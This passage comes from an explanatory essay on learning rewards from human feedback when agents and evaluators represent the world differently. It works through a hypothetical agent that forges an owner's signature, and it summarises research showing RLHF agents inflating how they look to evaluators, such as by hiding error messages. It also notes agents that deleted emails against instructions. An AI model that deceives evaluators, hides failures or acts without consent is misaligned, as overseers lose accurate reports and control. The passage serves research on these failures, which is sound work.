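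They prove that an agent does much better if it judges all candidates on the same target, the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. If one of the candidates is correct, the agent's total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. But this agent learns by trying whatever might still be best. In the permission example, it would discover that the form-only state is inadequate by forging signatures, proceeding, and receiving −10, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a real office.

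An engineer can look for the gap without any rewards from forged cases. If the training records include full histories, the engineer can compare how the agent reached each state in the data with how its new plan would reach it. In the always-ask data, every signed form follows a request to the owner, but the new plan reaches a signed form without asking. The data therefore don't support the reward estimate for proceeding when the agent hasn't asked. This check will also flag harmless differences, such as a new pen, so a person still has to judge which ones matter.

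The engineer can then supply the missing cases by forcing the agent to forge the signature and proceed in some simulated runs. If 1% of runs begin this way and the agent asks in the rest, the prediction test can detect the difference between −10 and 1, even from one forged case and one genuine case. But adding these runs to the training data would barely change the agent's behaviour. With the form-only state, the estimate for proceeding falls from 1 to 0.86. The planner then calculates 0.86 for signing and 0.59 for asking, so the agent still forges the signature. To benefit from the test, the engineer has to change the state so that it records who signed, or change the reward.

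## Learning human preferences when people and agents represent the world differently

An engineer who wants the state to record who signed the form must first know that consent matters to the owner. Often nobody has written this down, so the engineer trains a reward model on people's judgements of what the agent did. People judge in their own terms, such as whether the owner agreed, while the reward model usually receives the agent's state and action. Abel and colleagues point out that a designer, Alice, may know far more about the task than her agent, Bob, can represent or perceive. They leave open what to do when Alice does not know how Bob represents state, which is usually the case when the state is learned.

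### Fitting a sum to judgements of whole runs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, an evaluator typically compares two runs and picks the better one. The standard model of this choice is

$$P(\text{run 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs and $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work assumes that each return is a sum of separate rewards, one for each state and action.

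The permission example shows the errors this assumption can cause. Suppose the owner watches whole runs and values them correctly, but the reward model receives only the form, the step number and the action. The table lists the four runs that reach a signed form. The last column gives the least-squares fit for each run's sum of rewards when the data contain equal numbers of all four runs.

| Run | Owner's value | Best-fitting sum |
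|---|---|---|
| Ask, then proceed | 0.9 | −1.85 |
| Ask, then stop | −0.1 | 2.65 |
| Forge, then proceed | −10 | −7.25 |
| Forge, then stop | 0 | −2.75 |

An agent that maximises the fitted reward asks for permission and then stops even when the owner grants it. It earns −0.1 per run instead of 0.7, although the owner made no mistakes. Comparisons would not help, because no reward defined on these inputs can favour both proceeding after asking and stopping after a forgery.

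The agent doesn't need to share the person's concepts, as long as its state keeps every distinction that affects the person's reward. But nobody has a full list of those distinctions, and the person may care about facts that the agent's history doesn't contain.

### Values about things nobody observes

*The Pointers Problem*, a post by the researcher John Wentworth, argues that this difficulty is built into human values. People care about other people, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see and hear. Quantities that a model infers rather than observes directly are called latent variables. Wentworth claims that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world, and that they concern the true values of those variables. For example, someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, but may never find out whether they are.

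In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if its pictures happen to include news of mass graves, and otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may then learn that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

If the person ranked the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, they would have to predict what each action leads to. That may be too much work, or their model of the world may be poor. The action may also not fit their concepts at all, as in Wentworth's example of asking a premodern person about genetic engineering. Watching what people do leaves gaps as well, because we can't learn from a person's choices how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect.

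Some latent variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI that adopts the person's model will predict the world badly, and one that keeps a better model will have no variable for the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth thinks that many concepts do correspond to something. Trees form a recurring pattern, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien would have a use for the concept. But this argument relies on the concept's predictive power, so it doesn't extend to a causally inert fact, such as who rightfully owns a house after a perfect forgery.

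### Categories as part of what people value

So far the person's categories have served only as inputs to their values. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in humans, dividing up the possibilities is itself part of valuing. Masha, the paper's main example, grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who rejects the dietary laws. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She could end up with a different meal if she asked "spicy or not spicy?" instead.

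The argument has two empirical steps. The first is that people's divisions, like Masha's, carry information about values that can't be worked out from their current, explicit values. The second is that these divisions have intelligible causes, such as past values, culture and language. In one experiment Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

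The rival view is that categories merely reflect values. This is plausible for a robot whose designer fixes its goal first and then picks the most useful representation, such as a floor plan for solving a hedge maze or a map of hedge heights for trimming it. Aronowitz replies that human categories don't arise this way, so they contribute something of their own. The weakest step in this argument seems to be from "carries information about values" to "is part of valuing", since a critic can accept all the evidence and still call Masha's question a leftover habit. On the rival view she should change only the habit, whereas on Aronowitz's view Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict in either direction.

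Categories affect preference learning on both views. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option that is better for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and chooses double because they are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't think to divide the options that way. A reward model trained on his choices would assign higher reward to double panes. Comparisons between coated and uncoated windows would have revealed what he cares about, but the engineer would have to think to ask for them.

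### Learning a memory from judgements

If nobody can list the distinctions that matter, a reward model might learn them from the judgements themselves. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give an early demonstration. They assume that the person watches a run in order and that some memory $m_t$ builds up along the way:

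$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Each training example is a whole run labelled with its total value. The learner infers the reward function $R$, the update rule $\delta$ and the initial memory by minimising the squared error of its predicted totals. This is multiple instance learning, in which labels belong to collections and the learner must estimate values for the items inside them.

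Early and colleagues tested five tasks. In four of them an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, its state is just its position, and its reward comes from a treasure zone:

- Timer: each step in the zone earns −1 for the first half of the run and 1 after that.
- Moving: the zone slides left and right at constant speed.
- Key: the zone earns nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
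- Charger: the zone earns more the longer the agent has spent at a charging zone, up to a maximum.

The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent controls a spacecraft. The agent has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

The baseline scores each step separately and adds up the scores, as in the standard assumption. The other three models use an LSTM, a recurrent network, with a memory of two numbers. The first predicts the total from the final memory, and its rewards are the changes in the predicted total from step to step. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds these up. The third also feeds the current step directly into the reward prediction, so the memory only has to carry information about the past. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted totals on new runs. The Lunar Lander figures use a different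 scale and average the best five of ten training runs.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Memory, predicts the total | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Memory, predicts each reward | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Memory plus current step | 0.61 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

A model can predict total reward accurately and still predict individual rewards badly. On Timer, where true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the model that predicts only the total had a mean squared error of 101.8 on individual rewards, compared with 0.07 for the model in the last row.

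Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, adding the learned memory to each agent's state. Agents trained with the last model performed best, with results close to those of agents given the true reward and the true hidden information. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperformed those agents, perhaps because the learned reward guided them more smoothly. Agents given the true reward but only the ordinary state did poorly because that state omits information the reward depends on.

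A program supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with people. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped labels between runs. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels. But each label was a number for a whole run, which is more informative than the comparisons people usually give, and the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough.

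The learned memory also failed when the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there. The memory gradually drifted until the model predicted reward, as though the agent had picked up the key. The training data probably contained very few such runs, since the researchers had selected for runs that reached the treasure with the key. As with the agent that always asked for permission, the data did not separate two facts that usually go together, in this case being in the treasure zone and having the key.

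*Preference Transformer* (2023) moved from programmed labels to real human preferences. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step of a short segment of behaviour. The segment's score is

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

and the network learns to give higher scores to the segments people prefer. Agents trained on the learned rewards could solve complex navigation and locomotion tasks and control a simulated robot arm, and the weights picked out critical events within a segment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests a different route, which is to learn a recurrent state representation in which the rewards are Markov. In 2023 its authors knew of no work on this, although the memory that Early and colleagues pass to their agents does much the same job.

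### A bias or a fact

Judgements can depend on history because an earlier event matters or because people misremember and misweigh what they saw. The peak-end rule is a well-known example of the second: people rate a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one experience has a single minute worth −8, and another has the same minute followed by one worth −4. The totals are −8 and −12. If people average the worst minute and the last, they rate the experiences at −8 and −6, and prefer the second even though its total is worse.

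A memory containing the worst minute so far is enough to reproduce these ratings. The extra minute of pain then earns a reward of 2, because it raises the rating from −8 to −6, and an agent trained on this reward would add mildly unpleasant endings to painful experiences. Early and colleagues use the same formula for such a bias as for a missing fact. They note that the memory can stand for something in the environment that the person noticed, or for something in the person's mind.

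We therefore can't tell which of these the model has learned just by checking that it predicts the labels well. One check is to change how the evaluator learns about the run. An owner who cares about consent should reject a forgery whether it appears in a video or a written log. Someone swayed by a gentle ending may change their rating after seeing the minutes listed one by one. If they don't, they may prefer experiences that improve, which is a genuine preference about order and belongs in the reward.

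Some judgements fit neither description well. Abel and colleagues cite a finding that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learning agent's whole policy, not just its current state. A trainer might praise a beginner for a clumsy step and ignore the same step from an expert. This is sensible teaching, but a reward model that treats the praise as a measure of the step's value will be inaccurate.

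### Evaluators who see part of what happened

The owner in the earlier table saw everything, but real evaluators often see only a log, a video or a finished product. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the agent sees the full state of the world. The evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about which run produced them, and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if they were based on the actual returns, so it learns the evaluator's expected return instead.

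In one of their examples, an agent has installed Python for a user and can also try to install an add-on package. Relative to stopping, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1. By default the log shows only failures, so it is quiet both when the package installs correctly and when the agent never tries. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the user dislikes the clutter, which lowers the payoff by $r$. Suppose that attempts succeed 90% of the time and $r = 1$. The last two columns depend on the probability the evaluator assigns to success when the log is quiet.

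| Agent's choice | True value | Judged value, belief 50% | Judged value, belief 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with the default log | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install with the detailed log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Installing with the default log is best, but the agent doesn't do it under either of the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent does nothing and gets credit for a success, while a more doubtful evaluator leads it to produce a log that the user doesn't want.

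Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the expected return as the evaluator judges it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates runs, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-$ be the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another, if its $E^+$ is higher and it looks at least as good to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its $E^-$ and its true return are both lower. If RLHF selects a policy that looks at least as good as an optimal policy but has a lower true return, the left side of the equation must be larger for the selected policy, so its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ must be lower. Lang and colleagues conclude that whenever RLHF with unlimited data selects a suboptimal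 policy in this setting, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. Their theorem assumes that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees.

Another example shows when it pays to hide errors. The agent can install some software openly or with error messages switched off. An open failure is worth 5 less than not trying, and a hidden one is worth $5 + r$ less because the user can't fix it promptly. If the evaluator sees a quiet log and suspects a hidden failure with probability $p$, they mark the run down by $p(5+r)$. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever

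$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 5$, the evaluator has to be at least 50% suspicious to remove the incentive. But suspicion also penalizes an agent that was right not to try, because that agent leaves a quiet log too. If success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent makes an attempt that isn't worth making, just to show an open failure.

### Why a richer agent state does not help

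In these examples, the agent already has a complete state, but the evaluator is missing information. If two runs look the same to the evaluator, they get the same labels on average, and adding detail to the agent's state can't recover a difference that isn't in the labels.

In the permission example, give the agent its full history, but let the evaluator see only the final form and whether the work was done. Suppose the evaluator believes that 95% of signatures on completed jobs are genuine. A signed form with completed work is then worth

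$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 0.355$$

in their eyes, whoever signed it. Asking, and proceeding if the form comes back signed, looks worth 0.26 on average, because the owner sometimes refuses. Forging looks worth 0.355, so the agent forges. It can tell the two kinds of signature apart perfectly well, but it has learned the same reward for both. An engineer who tested for an omitted fact by adding the history to the reward predictor would find no improvement, because the form and the finished work already predict the labels as well as anything can.

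One remedy is to model what the evaluator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators rewarded it because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. If the learner correctly models this belief, it can attribute the reward to grasping the ball rather than to putting the hand in front of it.

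If the evaluator's beliefs are known, each judgement gives an equation for a weighted average of the returns of the runs the evaluator thought possible. In the Python example, Lang and colleagues show that these equations determine every return up to a constant. This requires the reward to be Markov relative to the world's states, so that runs passing through the same states share unknowns. If each whole run could have its own value, the quiet log would leave one more unknown than the equations can determine. Making the reward depend on the full history fixed the mismatch in the first table, but here it would make the returns ambiguous again.

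Ambiguity can remain even when the reward is Markov. In the error-hiding example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the error messages were switched off. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that they were, the learner can raise the value of a success with messages off by 4 and lower the value of a success with messages on by 1 without changing any predicted judgement. The learner might then conclude that hiding messages is good in itself.

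Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to assume that people hold probabilities over entire runs. In their version, a person has beliefs about features, such as how far the hand grasped the ball, and a run's value is a weighted sum of its features. The learner can recover the value of every run if each run's true feature values are a linear combination of the feature values that evaluators believe across all the observations. For example, if every video comes from the front and evaluators always believe "90% grasping, 10% hovering", their ratings give one equation for two unknown weights. A side view in which they recognise hovering adds a second equation, so the learner can solve for both weights. Lang and Forré present this as theory, and applying it in practice still requires finding out what evaluators believe.

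### What each repair requires

When the evaluator does know the relevant fact but the agent's state omits it, one option is to leave the agent's own features almost unchanged and add an external monitor. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) does this with an automaton, called a restraining bolt, that uses its own sensors to track how far a rule written in a logic for sequences of events has been satisfied. The automaton sends the agent extra reward and one additional input, the automaton's current state. A reward machine would serve a similar purpose, but with a restraining bolt the designer never has to describe how the automaton's features relate to the agent's.

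In one example, a robot at a cocktail party should bring each guest one drink and one snack, but no alcohol to minors. The robot represents where people and items are, but only the automaton represents who the guests are, how old they are and what they have already received. With two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation. In a version of the video game Breakout, two agents with different abilities used a single automaton to learn to remove the bricks column by column from left to right.

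De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning on pairs of agent state and automaton state is enough for optimal behaviour. In their example, this seems to depend on the guests sitting in fixed places, which lets the robot learn by trial and error that a certain seat shouldn't get beer, without any concept of age. If the guests changed seats, neither the robot's features nor the record of deliveries would show where the minor was sitting, so the pair would no longer be a Markov state.

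Another option is to let the goal shape the state from the start. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) proposes that state representations should emerge from an agent's goals as it interacts with its environment, and illustrates this with a task in which rodents choose based on smells. For a learned state, this would mean using the training signal from human feedback to update the network that computes $\phi$, so that it preserves the distinctions people care about.

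| Repair | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing variable | Someone who knows which fact matters and can measure it | Facts nobody thought of |
| Keep more history | Room for the history and enough data to learn from it | Facts the agent never observed |
| Learn a memory from labels | Labels that vary with the fact, and runs that separate it from others | Rare cases; it also learns biases |
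| Attach an external automaton | A precise rule and separate sensors | Rules nobody can write down; agent states that don't show where the rule applies |
| Let feedback reshape the state | Access to the network, and feedback broad enough to cover later goals | Distinctions the feedback hasn't yet needed |

Adding a variable to the state is the simplest repair when someone can name the variable. For example, a request for consent is easy to record. The automaton suits a few firm rules, especially if the agent lacks the sensors to check them. A learned memory is most useful when people recognise good behaviour but can't define it, as when judges score a gymnastics routine. Keeping more history is safe in principle, but Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

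More history, a learned memory and a reshaped state all rely on labels to show what matters, so these repairs won't capture a relevant fact that the evaluator can't see. Adding a new variable has the same problem unless the designer also writes its effect into the reward. The automaton can still work because its own sensors supply both the fact and the reward. Otherwise, the designer has to show evaluators more or model what they believed.

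### When the fact is already represented

Large pretrained models may make much of this easier. They learn from human writing, and representing the difference between a registered owner and a rightful one helps them predict what people will write about a disputed house. Even a distinction with no other consequences affects what people say. This makes Wentworth's dilemma less severe, because a single model can predict the world well and also contain people's concepts, including that of a ghost. Lang and Forré hope to build on such models. Their method would not require a model's internal features to match the evaluator's, as long as a linear translation between the two fits the evaluator's beliefs.

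An agent can have the concept of forgery without knowing whether this particular signature is forged, which still depends on what the agent observed and kept. Even if the state contains that fact, the reward model may give it little weight. Suppose a pretrained network represents both "the form has a signature" and "the owner agreed", and the reward model learns a weight for each. In the labelled data, the two always occur together. The reward for proceeding is 1 when both are true and −10 when neither is, so any two weights that add up to 11 fit the data perfectly.

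Training methods often favour small weights, which then settle the split. If the two signals are equally strong inside the network, each contributes 5.5, and the predicted reward for proceeding after a forgery is −4.5. If the signature's signal is four times as strong, it contributes

$$11 \times \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.35$$

and the prediction becomes 0.35. Forgery then looks worthwhile, although the state clearly shows that the owner never agreed. Something similar happened with the agents that were told not to delete emails, some of which deleted them even when the instruction was still in front of them.

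An error in the learned reward is still much easier to correct when the state represents the relevant fact than when it omits it. In this example, adding a single forged case with the correct label of −10 forces the signature's contribution to 0 and that of the owner's agreement to the full 11. If the state had merged forged and genuine signatures, no number of labels could have done this. But someone has to think of including a forgery, and the person labeling it has to be able to recognize it as one.
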